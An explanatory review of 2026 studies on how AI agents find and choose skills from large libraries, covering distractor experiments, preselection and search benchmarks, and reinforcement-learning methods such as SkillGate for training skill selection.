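Liu, Chen and Zhang tested whether agents miss skills in a long list because the descriptions are too vague to tell apart. They gave the same models the same list of 1,000 distractors and correct skills, but asked them only to name up to five useful skills for the task. The models named 73.9% of the correct skills. GLM-5 named 82.5%, although it had read only 20.9% while working on the tasks.

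When the list contained no distractors, the models named 98.4% of the correct skills, compared with the 73.6% they read during a task. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because naming a skill is less demanding than opening and using it. Distractors lowered recall by a quarter when the models only had to name skills, and by nearly two thirds during tasks, which suggests that most of the difficulty arises when the agent has to choose and work at the same time.

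On ten of the tasks, Liu, Chen and Zhang added an instruction to consider skills before starting, which helped only partly. The share of runs that read nothing fell from 62.2% to 15.7%, and recall rose from 18.6% to 44.6%. But the agents' opening plans still named only 39.9% of the correct skills, compared with 70.6% when the same models only had to choose skills.

In one run, GLM-5 had to build an adaptive cruise control system. It wrote a plan to load three skills (`pid-controller`, `vehicle-dynamics` and `simulation-metrics`) but opened only the first before continuing with the task, and the run failed. Clearer descriptions would not have helped, because the model had already identified the skills it needed.

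Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that during a task, each description works like an instruction to read a file if a certain situation arises, so a thousand descriptions compete with the user's request. When the model only has to choose a file, it may treat the same descriptions as items to compare. They call this an interpretation because they observed what the models did, not how they processed the list.

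### What the other descriptions do

A list of 1,000 skills is also long, and long contexts can reduce a model's performance whatever they contain. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested the effect of length separately from the effect of the distractors' meaning. They kept every distractor's place in the list but replaced its text with placeholders of about the same length, and left the correct skills readable. The table shows results for this masking test on the ten-task subset with 1,000 distractors.

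| What the researchers masked in the distractors | Correct skills read |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% |
| Names | 43.7% |
| File locations | 47.5% |
| Names and locations | 51.7% |
| Descriptions | 63.3% |
| Everything | 63.9% |

With no distractors, agents read 73.5% of the correct skills on these tasks. Masking everything therefore undid most of the loss while the list stayed about as long, so length can't be the main cause. Masking only the descriptions worked about as well. Most rows come from a single run per task and model, so small differences between them mean little.

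Masking leaves the correct skills as the only readable entries in a list of placeholders, so they stand out as they never would in a real library. Some of the recovery may come from this and not from the removal of competing descriptions. Either way, the agent does much better when it doesn't have to sort through a thousand meaningful alternatives.

In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) of Databricks reached a similar conclusion about length using a different method. The pass rate was up to 21% lower with a library of 202 skills than with a small set of helpful ones. They split this drop into two effects. The first, which they call skill shadowing, is that the agent selects wrong skills more often as the library grows. They also found context overhead, where the longer context makes the agent perform worse even when it has selected correctly.

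Suppose an agent passes 60% of runs in which it reads the right skill and 30% of the others. With the small library it reads the right skill in 90% of runs, so its pass rate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57%. With the full library it reads the right skill in only 70% of runs, which alone would lower its pass rate to 51%. That six-point drop is due to shadowing. If the measured pass rate is 50%, the remaining one-point drop is due to context overhead.

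Song and Wei estimated that shadowing grew with the library, while context overhead stayed too small to distinguish from zero. Filler text did lower scores in Cho and Park's trials, but the search that returned it may have caused some of the drop.

*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with descriptions that are always in context. The researchers turned novels into skills and had agents answer questions about them. In one arrangement, each book was a single skill with an index of its chapters in the body of SKILL.md. In the other, each chapter was a separate skill, so all the chapter descriptions were in context from the start. GPT-5.4-mini, running in the Pi harness, answered 91.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the first arrangement and 64.0% with the second.

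In Codex, the same model did equally well on a single book with one skill for the whole book or one per chapter. When He and colleagues gave it twenty books at once, it scored 46.2% on open English questions with one skill per book and 26.7% with one per chapter. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code showed a smaller gap. These agents were looking up passages, not choosing procedures, and the per-chapter arrangement also added a layer of routing, so the skill descriptions may not account for the whole loss. Still, the result favours putting closely related procedures into one skill with an internal index instead of publishing each separately.

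According to *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), a report from the software company Workday, Qwen3-8B became worse at finding the right skill as the library grew, even when the context contained the full text of every skill.

### Choosing before the task starts

If choosing and working interfere with each other, the harness can separate them by preselection. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested three ways to cut the library to at most five skills before the agent begins:

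- A language model reads the full list of names and descriptions and picks from it.
- Embedding search converts the task and each skill's metadata into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the five skills closest to the task.
- A hybrid method has a model write several short queries, collects about 100 candidates by embedding search, and lets the model pick from those.

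The agent still decides which of the five to open. At 10,000 distractors, the researchers left out the two methods that give a model the whole list because they considered them infeasible.

| Method | Correct skills read (1,000 distractors) | Pass@3 (1,000) | Correct skills read (10,000) | Pass@3 (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-task selection | 27.4% | 38.6% | – | – |
| Model picks from full list | 62.0% | 51.6% | – | – |
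| Embedding search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 50.4% |

With 1,000 distractors, the hybrid method and letting the model pick from the full list both restored Pass@3 to about its level without distractors. At 10,000, the hybrid method kept most of that gain. A single search query tends to match one part of a multi-step task, while separate queries cover more of the steps. The first 100 results of a single query included every correct skill for 78.0% of tasks, compared with 86.2% for the pooled results of several queries.

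Preselection made little difference in small libraries. With ten distractors, all three preselection methods scored slightly below in-task selection. With 100, letting the model pick from the full list scored 54.9%, against 49.4% for in-task selection. That gap is hard to tell from noise, because scores differed by more than that even with no distractors, when every method offered the agent almost the same skills. In that case, GLM-5's Pass@3 was 57.3% with in-task selection and 65.9% with a model's preselection. The 13-point average gain at 1,000 distractors is more convincing.

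Preselecting skills also saves tokens in a large library. The metadata for 1,000 skills is about 36,000 tokens, and an agent that calls the model dozens of times sends the list again with each call. At that size, in-task selection used 1.97 million tokens per run, compared with 547,000 when a model preselected skills from the full list.

Preselection delays the start of the task. With 1,000 distractors, the median delay was 19 seconds when a single model chose the skills and 41 seconds with the hybrid method. That hardly matters in a 17-minute run, the average here, but it would be annoying in a conversation. A more serious drawback of fixed preselection is that the agent can't go back for a discarded skill if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one. The tasks had 2.52 correct skills on average, of which the hybrid method passed 1.97 to the agent and the single model 1.78.

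### From supplied skills to a public library

Random distractors are a somewhat artificial test because competing skills in a real library often cover the same subject. Liu, Ji and colleagues tested more realistic competition in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026). They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each under progressively harder conditions. The table shows average pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code.

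| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct skills supplied, agent told to read them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Correct skills supplied, agent decides what to read | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Distractors added, five skills in all | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a library that includes the correct skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a library without the correct skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
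| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Letting the agent decide which skills to read lowered the pass rate by 4 points for Opus and nearly 10 for Qwen. When the list held only correct skills, Opus read all of them in just 49% of runs. Adding distractors reduced this to 31% and lowered its pass rate by another 8 points. Liu, Ji and colleagues found the distractors by searching for skills that suited the task. They kept the list at five skills, so no more than four plausible alternatives caused the additional drop.

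Kimi K2.5, in a third harness called Terminus-2, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs when it had only the correct ones, compared with 62% for Opus. Forcing Kimi to read everything made little difference. It passed 38.5% of runs when the prompt required this and 38.9% when it chose what to read.

The last condition removes the correct skills from the library. Opus then scored three points above its baseline without skills, and it opened a skill in only 16% of runs. Qwen and Kimi scored below their baselines, Kimi with 19.8% against 21.8%. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that unsuitable skills are more likely to mislead weaker models. The evidence for that is thin, because with 252 runs in each condition, Kimi's deficit is about five runs, Qwen's is about two, and Opus's gain is about eight. A safer conclusion is that public skills made almost no difference to any of the three models on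 tasks for which nobody had written a skill.

### Searching for skills and rewriting them

Part of the decline occurs because the searches miss correct skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues measured recall at 5, the share of correct skills that appear in the first five results. A single embedding search with the task description as the query found 47.0%. Opus found 63.1% with embedding search when it could write its own queries and search again after seeing the results. With only keyword search, it found 26.6%, probably because tasks and the skills that would help with them are often described in different words. The best version combined keyword and embedding search and also indexed the text of each SKILL.md, but it still missed about a third of the correct skills (65.5% recall).

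The researchers then tried to improve the skills that a search returned. In the more compute-intensive method, an agent first attempts the task using the retrieved skills, without access to the checker. It notes what helped and what misled it, then writes a new set of skills for a second agent. This raised Opus's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library included the correct skills, and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%. Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it misjudged which skills had been useful.

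The rewriting agent can also combine skills. One task asked for a neural-network layer split across several processes. The agent retrieved a skill on splitting the weights and another with patterns for custom gradient functions, but it read only the first and produced code that failed with more than one process. After the two parts were combined into a single skill, the new code passed every test.

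Rewriting helped much less when the correct skills were absent. Opus fell from 38.4% to 37.9%, while Kimi and Qwen gained 3.3 and 1.8 points. GPT-5.4, used as an automated judge, rated the retrieved skills' coverage of each task lower in this condition than in those where rewriting worked. It seems an agent can extract and rearrange useful material but can't supply what none of the skills contains.

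On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, retrieval raised the pass rate of Opus from 57.7% to 61.4%, and rewriting raised it to 65.5%. Public skills can therefore help on tasks that were not designed around skills. It is unclear how much of the further gain comes from the skills, because rewriting also gives the agent a full practice attempt and the study did not test an agent that practises without skills.

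A method that uses less compute improves each skill in advance, without reference to any task. It raised Opus's score from 40.1% to 42.0% on SkillsBench and from 61.4% to 63.3% on Terminal-Bench, but barely improved Qwen's scores in the same two conditions.

### Unrelated and similar distractors

In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) kept the number of distractors at 50 and compared three types: unrelated skills, skills from the same domain, and skills very similar to the correct ones. The models could list, search and read skills before making a final selection, but they did not carry out the task.

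The researchers scored each selection by F1, which penalises both missing skills and unnecessary ones:

F1 = 2c / (s + g),

where c is the number of correct skills selected, s the number of skills selected in total, and g the number of correct skills for the task. A perfect selection scores 1, and a selection with no correct skill scores 0.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 with unrelated distractors and 0.59 with very similar ones. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.70 to 0.46. Scores with distractors from the same domain were in between. In the wholesaler's library, 50 skills about slide design and holiday planning would therefore interfere less with `invoice-matching` than 50 variants of invoice checking from other firms.

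F1 can be the same whether a model selects too few skills or too many. If a task has two correct skills, a model that selects only one of them scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. A model that selects both, plus two distractors, scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), which is also 0.67.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues increased the number of distractors, which were real skills, in steps up to 50,000. A lasting drop in F1 of at least 0.10 occurred at about 27 distractors for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Opus 4.7. With 50,000 distractors, GPT-5.5 selected no correct skill in 60% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 40%. The failure rates reported for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with a sample of ten cases, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight. The order of the models is more informative and suggests that stronger models can handle longer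 lists when their only task is to choose skills.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these experiments, though neither is its maker's latest. Both also did full tasks with five distractors, two unrelated and three similar. Zhu and colleagues had picked tasks that agents rarely solve without the right skill, so wrong choices should lower the pass rate. Opus 4.7's pass rate fell from 88% to 80%, and GPT-5.5's from 80% to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 2 points, although its F1 dropped from 0.98 to 0.78.

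The difference between choosing skills well and passing the checker also matters when developers train models on recorded runs. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on runs that had passed the checker, and its pass rate fell from 8% to 6%. When they used only the passing runs that also showed good selection and use of skills, the pass rate rose to 24%. Some of the passing runs had apparently reached the answer by trial and error, which made them poor training examples.

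### Reading too little or reading the wrong file

The evidence supports only part of one possible explanation that would reconcile these findings, which is that long lists make agents read too little, while similar skills make them read the wrong file.

Similarity accounts for many wrong choices. In the experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang, agents facing random distractors seldom opened a wrong file. At 1,000 distractors, about half of the runs in which an agent opened a wrong file involved a near-duplicate. The SkillCoach comparison also suggests that similarity matters, since F1 fell sharply when only the type of distractor changed.

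The number of distractors does not account for all the under-reading, however. Opus 4.6 left correct skills unread in half of its runs with no distractors, and did so more often after Liu, Ji and colleagues added up to four that resembled the correct skills. Similar distractors can therefore make an agent read fewer skills, as well as read the wrong ones, perhaps because an agent with several plausible options opens one and moves on, or opens none.

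In real libraries, number and similarity also increase together, because a larger library is more likely to contain another skill for the same job. Liu, Chen and Zhang drew their distractors at random. With 100 distractors in the list, no agent read a near-duplicate in place of a correct skill, but with 1,000 this happened in 3.8% of runs. Song and Wei's library of 202 skills may have contained more overlap than a random draw of that size, which would help explain why they emphasise wrong selections.

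The agent's job during the experiment matters at least as much. An agent with a task to finish often fails to look at the list at all, which can't happen when the model is required to submit a selection. Tests of selection alone therefore tend to miss this failure, the most common one in Liu, Chen and Zhang's runs, however many distractors the tests include.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the measures. Recall doesn't count skills the agent read unnecessarily, and F1 combines those with the skills it missed in a single score. A split like Song and Wei's separates choosing a skill from doing the task, but by itself it doesn't distinguish a run that opened the wrong skill from one that opened none. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies the number and similarity of distractors independently, has agents do full tasks, and counts each kind of reading error separately.

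The distinction also affects how much preselection can help. A search step easily removes slide-design skills from the invoice task, but it tends to keep the other invoice-checking skills because they closely match the request. The agent must then choose among a few close alternatives, much like the slate of five on which Opus lost 8 points. Preselection works well when the problem is the number of skills, but if a library has five overlapping invoice skills, someone also needs to merge them or write descriptions that set them apart.

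## Benchmarks of search over large libraries

Preselection restored much of the success that agents lost to long lists of distractors, so the quality of its search matters. Running an agent for every measurement is slow and expensive, and most search benchmarks leave the agent out. They give a search system a request and a library, then check whether the shortlist contains the skills needed for the request. Researchers can test thousands of requests this way, but the scores don't show what an agent would do with the shortlist.

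### How a search cuts a library to a slate

The simplest method, keyword matching, scores each skill by the words it shares with the request. BM25, the usual formula, gives rare words more weight, so "invoice" counts for more than "file". Keyword matching works well for exact terms, such as the name of a file format, but it can't match a request about "bills" to a skill about "invoices".

Embedding search can make that connection, since its vectors represent meaning. The software computes the skills' vectors before any query arrives, which keeps each search fast, but it has to compress each skill into a few vectors, often just one.

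A reranker is a model that reads the request and a candidate skill together and scores how well they fit. It can pick up finer differences, but it must run once per candidate, so it usually scores only the top 20 or so results from a faster first stage. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time of 20 milliseconds for embedding search over about 80,000 skills, and 496 milliseconds with a reranker for the top 20.

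In model-run search, a language model writes and revises its own queries, as Opus did with the 34,198-skill library. Each round uses tokens and takes time.

Many systems combine several rankings by giving each skill 1 / (60 + rank) points for its place in each ranking and adding up the points. A skill that comes second in both the keyword and the embedding ranking gets 2/62 = 0.0323 points, slightly more than the 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 points for a skill that comes first in one and fourth in the other.

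### Recall@k and related scores

Recall@k is the share of the required skills that appear in the first k results. If the October invoices require both the `invoice-matching` and `currency-conversion` skills, and a search ranks them second and eighth, Recall@1 is 0, Recall@5 is 1/2 and Recall@10 is 1. A benchmark averages these values over all its requests.

Hit@1 is the share of requests for which a correct skill comes first. Completeness@10 is the share for which the first ten results include every correct skill. NDCG@10 gives a correct skill more credit the closer it is to the top, and a perfect ranking scores 100.

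Recall@k never falls as the list of results grows, and irrelevant results don't lower it, so a search that returned the whole library would have perfect recall.

### What the description leaves out

Zheng and colleagues searched for the correct skills for 75 SkillsBench tasks among roughly 80,000 entries, most of them from a public collection. For a harder version, they had GPT-4o-mini write 780 plausible but wrong skills. Some solve a different problem in the same field, some use the same technology for a different purpose, and some are broader and lack the specific ability the task requires. For a task that needs `speech-to-text`, which transcribes recordings, one wrong candidate is `video-subtitle-sync`, which only adjusts the timing of subtitles.

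The table shows Hit@1, averaged over the versions with and without the generated skills. Each system combines an embedding model with a reranker.

| Search system | Name and description | Name and rewritten description | Name, description and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, two 0.6B models | 26.7% | 56.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3, two 8B models | 24.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| SkillRouter, two 0.6B models trained for the job | 27.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% |

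When the search excluded the body, it ranked a correct skill first for only about a quarter of the tasks. Nearly every skill has a description, but the median description is 21 words long and the median body is 704. The generated skills lowered Hit@1 for the 8B pair from 29.3% to 18.7% when the search used only metadata, but Hit@1 stayed at 68.0% when the search included the body.

For the middle column, GPT-5.4-mini wrote a new description of 40 to 60 words for each correct skill, based on its body. This recovered most of the loss for the two untrained pairs and over half of it for SkillRouter. However, the test favors rewriting because the competing skills kept their old descriptions. Training also helps. An embedding model that Zheng and colleagues trained on metadata alone reached 51.3%, compared with 65.3% for one trained on full entries.

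SkillRouter's lead over the much larger 8B pair amounts to only four or five of the 75 tasks. On a second set of 256 requests written by a model, the lead shrank to 0.4 points, but indexing the body still added 17 to 21 points. The benefit of indexing the body is therefore better supported than the ranking of the systems. It is also easy to apply, because search software can index bodies without putting them in the agent's context window.

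### A larger test with synthetic requests

*SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark with far more requests. It splits 16,129 public skills into 10,123 for training search models and 6,006 for testing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 4,392 test requests from the names and descriptions of one to three skills at a time, and three experts reviewed them.

| Search system | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
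|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.7 | 59.4% |
| Harrier 0.6B, the best general-purpose model | 70.3 | 76.2% |
| SkillRouter's embedding model | 73.5 | 78.2% |
| SkillRet 0.6B | 81.1 | 87.7% |
| SkillRet 8B | 86.4 | 93.3% |

The SkillRet models have an advantage on this benchmark because they trained on requests produced in almost the same way as the test requests, though a different model wrote the training requests. Real users tend to write shorter and vaguer requests than Claude's, which had a median length of 170 words.

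Kang and colleagues consistently got better results from indexing the full text than from indexing names and descriptions alone. If anything, their set-up should have favoured names and descriptions, because Claude wrote the requests without seeing the rest of the text.

Requests that need several skills are much harder. Before training on SkillRet, a 0.6B Qwen3 model found the correct skill in its first ten results for 83.8% of single-skill requests, but found all three for only 1.8% of three-skill requests. Training raised these figures to 92.1% and 42.1%.

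Public libraries often contain several skills that do the same job, and a benchmark that accepts only one of them penalises a system for returning another. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for such duplicates and then corrected the answer key. All 19 systems scored higher, by 3.3 points on average, and their order stayed the same. Uncorrected benchmarks may therefore understate how well search works while still ranking systems correctly.

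Better search did not lead to more completed tasks in the one agent test that Kang and colleagues ran. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code attempted 80 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each. With up to three retrieved skills in its context, it passed 65.8% of runs, compared with 65.5% without skills. The average cost per run fell from $0.86 to $0.78.

### Fixed search against model-run search

*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a fixed search could replace one run by a language model. It used the 34,000-skill collection from Liu, Ji and colleagues and reimplemented their method, in which a model searches and rewrites skills. Qwen3.5-397B attempted 89 SkillsBench tasks in the OpenHands harness.

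SkillSeek finds the 20 nearest skills by embedding search, reranks them and offers the agent the top five. With a 0.6B reranker, runs passed 44.2% of a task's checks on average, the same as with model-run search. The average was 42.0% with BM25 alone and 35.2% without skills.

The fixed search makes no paid model calls. Yang and colleagues report a total model cost of $27.41 without skills and $51.30 with model-run search, apparently for one pass through the 89 tasks. They itemise a cost of $27.54 for SkillSeek, but for a version that used a different reranker and scored 40.9%. They report that the agent's costs with the version that scored 44.2% were also within $0.50 of the cost without skills.

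The two equal scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Each comes from a single pass through the tasks, and Yang and colleagues treat differences below two points as noise. They claim only "observed parity", and note that showing equivalence would require repeated runs and a margin chosen in advance. Their copy of the rival method, which they call conservative, may also be weaker than the original. In a smaller library of 192 skills, the copy's rewriting step lowered the score by 7.3 points, whereas Liu, Ji and colleagues had reported a gain from rewriting for the same model.

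The second agent model, MiniMax-M2.7, adds little support because network failures or timeouts affected roughly half of its tasks. The result still makes a fixed search a sensible first choice, since model-run search costs nearly twice as much and would need a clear gain to justify that.

Yang and colleagues also found no benefit from indexing the body. Adding the opening of each body to the name and description changed the score from 33.8% to 32.8%, which is within the noise. This is consistent with the SkillRouter result because the two teams measured different things, and a search can put the correct skill first more often without the agent completing more of its work.

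### Longer lists and wrong siblings

A longer list is more likely to include the correct skill, but also more likely to include wrong ones. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. Each of its test cases pairs a correct skill with a sibling that does the same kind of job but violates one requirement of the request. The table shows Recall@k and the share of lists that contain the sibling, over 1,235 requests.

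| Search system | Recall@3 | Recall@20 | Sibling in top 3 | Sibling in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, a general embedding model | 0.811 | 0.937 | 0.329 | 0.833 |
| SkillRouter | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.386 | 0.590 |
| R3-Skill, another trained system | 0.944 | 0.987 | 0.393 | 0.577 |

With BGE-M3, lengthening the list from 3 to 20 adds the correct skill for about 156 requests and the sibling for about 622, roughly four times as many. The trained systems start with higher recall, so a longer list can help them even less.

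Ding and colleagues built about half of the cases by taking a concrete requirement from an existing benchmark task and changing the matching part of a similar skill so that it broke that requirement. In one example, the user wants a function that returns both a map and a set of distances. The altered skill calculates both but returns only the map, so it is misleading for this request but correct for a user who wants only the map.

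Most of the other cases pair two sound skills that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as one that gives the rules for deciding on a code change and one that summarises a past review. Search systems separate these pairs fairly easily. BGE-M3 put the sibling in its top three for 11% of these requests, compared with 67% of those taken from existing tasks. These easier requests make up 63% of the requests in the table, so the averages depend heavily on the mix.

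The labels look mostly sound, but the evidence comes largely from models and from checks of single passages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 judged a sample of 96 cases without seeing the labels, and both fully agreed with the recorded answer in 88. A review of the other eight found two faulty cases, a wider search found three more, and Ding and colleagues corrected them all. They have not measured agreement between human judges. The labels also show only that a passage in the sibling conflicts with the request, since the researchers didn't run whole skills to see whether an agent would fail.

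Ding and colleagues added a near-copy of every correct skill, so the rate of 0.833 measures how poorly a search separates near-copies when a library contains them. It doesn't estimate how often an ordinary search returns a wrong skill.

**Part of the problem is that the search reads too little text.** One reranker had a limit of 512 tokens for the request and the skill together. For 302 of the 411 requests from existing tasks, this cut off the passage where the siblings differed, so the reranker received identical text for both. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this happened for only 57 requests, and the sibling came first for 23.6% of requests instead of 31.9%. But the share of top-three lists with the correct skill and without its sibling rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Reading further can therefore put the right skill first more often, but the wrong one still appears close behind it in the results.

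The effect of a longer list on the agent seems to depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues gave four coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, either the first result or the first ten from SkillRouter. With ten results instead of one, the success rate fell from 29.9% to 26.0% on tasks that need one skill but rose from 26.5% to 28.6% on tasks that need several. The untrained 8B pair showed the same pattern. The study has no significance tests, but the pattern suggests that a fixed list length will be wrong for many requests.

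### When no skill fits

A search ranks whatever the library contains, so it returns five skills for any request unless it has a rule for returning fewer. The simplest rule is a minimum score. In their Terminal-Bench test, Kang and colleagues added a skill to the context only if its similarity to the request reached a threshold.

*SKILLBROWSER* (Ye, Jiang and Guo, 2026) first lets the agent decide whether to search or to solve the task without searching. If the agent searches, it describes the ability it needs. The search tool returns nothing if every candidate either lacks a required ability or scores below a threshold.

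SRA-Bench, a benchmark by Su and colleagues, has a library of 26,262 skills that mixes correct skills for its tasks with others from the web. The tasks include applying theorems, solving logic problems, calculating medical scores and writing code. Each of five models attempted the tasks with no skill, with the correct skill and with skills found by a search.

Some tasks needed no skill, meaning the model solved them both without one and with the correct one. When the system added search results to every such task, accuracy fell to 93.2%, so irrelevant or redundant instructions can make a model fail tasks it would otherwise solve. When the models decided whether to retrieve skills, they did so for 70.9% of these tasks and got 97.9% right. Some of this improvement may come from better queries, because the models also wrote their own.

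Letting models choose whether to search hurts those that don't recognise when they need help. GPT-5.4-mini retrieved anything for just 30.3% of the tasks it solved only with the correct skill. Its accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 72.4% with automatic search. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 26.2% when it could choose and 74.5% with automatic search. But GLM-5.1 improved from 77.1% with automatic search to 85.3% when it could choose.

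Ye and colleagues didn't report a separate test of the search tool's rule for returning nothing. SRA-Bench is poorly suited to such a test because every task has at least one correct skill in the library. The same is true of SkillRouter's tasks, SkillRet and Right Family, Wrong Skill. All four count an empty list as a miss, so they don't penalize a search for always returning something. A public library will often have nothing suitable, and these benchmarks don't test which search handles that case best.

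### From the shortlist to the finished task

A correct shortlist helps only if the agent reads the right entry and the entry improves its work. Zheng and colleagues found that better search only partly translated into more completed tasks. In the natural library, which excludes the generated skills, SkillRouter put a correct skill first for 76% of tasks and the untrained 8B pair did so for 68%. When given only the first result, the four agents succeeded in 27.6% of runs with SkillRouter and 25.8% with the untrained pair. They succeeded in 14.9% of runs without skills and 32.7% with the correct skills supplied, so most runs would have failed even with a perfect search.

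Search scores also give credit for skills that the agent never opens. In SkillSeek, the agent went with the first result on roughly 65% of tasks, but Recall@5 counts a correct skill in fifth place the same as one in first. Kang and colleagues put the retrieved skill bodies straight into the context window in their agent test, so the results didn't depend on whether the agent chose to open them.

Yang and colleagues measured the highest top-five recall, 72.2%, with Voyage rerank-2.5, a commercial reranker. But the agent scored 2.5 points lower on tasks where this reranker found a correct skill than on tasks where it didn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that the skills it found did not help. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and those where it found a correct skill may have been harder. Recall can be used to rule out a poor search system, but choosing between two good ones requires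 repeated agent runs on the same tasks.

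## Experiments that train models to choose skills

Search systems such as SkillRouter improve the shortlist of skills but leave the agent's own model unchanged. Several teams have instead tried to train that model to choose skills better while it works. Most of these experiments use small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because each experiment takes thousands of attempts and needs access to the model's internals.

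The usual method is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write out an ideal solution. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the text from good attempts more likely and the text from bad ones less likely.

Passing an easy task deserves less credit than passing a hard one. A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), allows for this by having the model attempt each task several times and comparing the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives an advantage,

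A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε),

where R is its score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts at the invoice task passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

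GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. If the agent opened `invoice-matching`, the right skill, but then made a mistake in the spreadsheet, the advantage of −0.58 applies to the few tokens that named the skill as well as to the spreadsheet work.

### A slate with five lookalikes

*SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, August 2026) studied this problem with Qwen3.5-9B. Its method is unrelated to the similarly named *SkillGATE* (2026), which finds skills by tree search.

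For each task, the agent sees 16 skills. One is correct and was written for the task. The researchers generated five misleading skills, which cover a neighbouring topic with a procedure that doesn't work for the task. The other ten, five relevant and five irrelevant, come from a public library of 2,045 skills. The agent sees each skill's name, one-line description and file path, with no hint of its category. It may read as many skills as it likes, although the prompt tells it to pick the most specific one and to read no more than one at the start.

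The researchers first trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example text. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning on 491 tasks, with eight attempts per task. No correct skill appears in both the training and the test tasks, so a model can't succeed by memorising skill names.

### What outcome reward does to the choice

One copy of the model was trained only on task outcomes. Li, Jiao and colleagues examined the tokens that named a skill in all 12,800 attempts from that training run. These tokens carried a median of 0.14% of an attempt's weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which would be seven tokens in an attempt of 5,000. The share in the longest attempts was about one-seventh as large as in the shortest.

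Nearly two in five attempts that read the correct skill received negative credit (a negative advantage) because their later work turned out worse than that of the other attempts. Among the longest attempts, this happened more than half the time.

Choosing the correct skill still mattered. On tasks where only some attempts read it, those attempts succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often than the others. The attempts may have differed in other ways, but a separate intervention produced almost the same gain. Limiting the list to the correct skill raised the fine-tuned model's pass rate from 37.1% to 48.2%. This also removed the 15 distractors, so the gain isn't purely the effect of reading the right file.

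An agent can choose the right skill and still fail the task, so outcome reward sometimes gives a correct read negative credit. If correct reads lead to success more often than wrong ones, they still receive more credit on average, and with enough attempts the reward should improve the model's choices. In practice the signal is weak and noisy, and 100 training steps were too few to overcome that. About 28% of the skills the model read were correct before reinforcement learning, and 29% were correct after training on outcomes alone. The model found the correct skill more often only because it opened more skills.

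### Separate credit for naming a skill

SkillGate removes every read request from the part of the training that depends on the outcome. The tokens that name a skill receive credit of their own. For each read a, the method first assigns a value u(a), which is 1 if the attempt read exactly one skill and that skill was correct, and 0 otherwise. The credit is

A_sel(a) = u(a) − ū,

where ū is the average of u over all the reads in the group of attempts.

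Take four attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Skills read | u | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The correct skill | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | A misleading skill | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | The correct skill and another | 0 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| 4 | None | – | None |

The four reads have an average value of 1/4, so the first attempt's read gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the other three each get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The third attempt opened the correct skill, but its read gets the same value as the second attempt's read of a wrong one. Without this rule, a model could get credit by opening every skill on the slate.

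If the first attempt then fails the task, its working steps receive negative credit as usual, but the model still becomes more likely to name that skill. The four credits always add up to zero, so this part of the training doesn't reward or punish reading in general. If every attempt reads only the correct skill, or none does, all the credits are zero.

Li, Jiao and colleagues also give the choice of skill more weight in training. They scale the two parts of the loss so that each has the same total token weight, then multiply the selection part by 0.20. The skill names therefore receive about a sixth of the combined weight (0.2 / 1.2), however long the attempts are.

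### More passes and fewer misleading reads

The test ran 161 tasks from the Claw-Eval benchmark once each and 56 tasks from SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two other benchmarks four times each, for a total of 385 trials. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model passed 157 trials (40.8%). Training on outcomes alone raised this to 181 (47.0%), and SkillGate raised it to 205 (53.2%).

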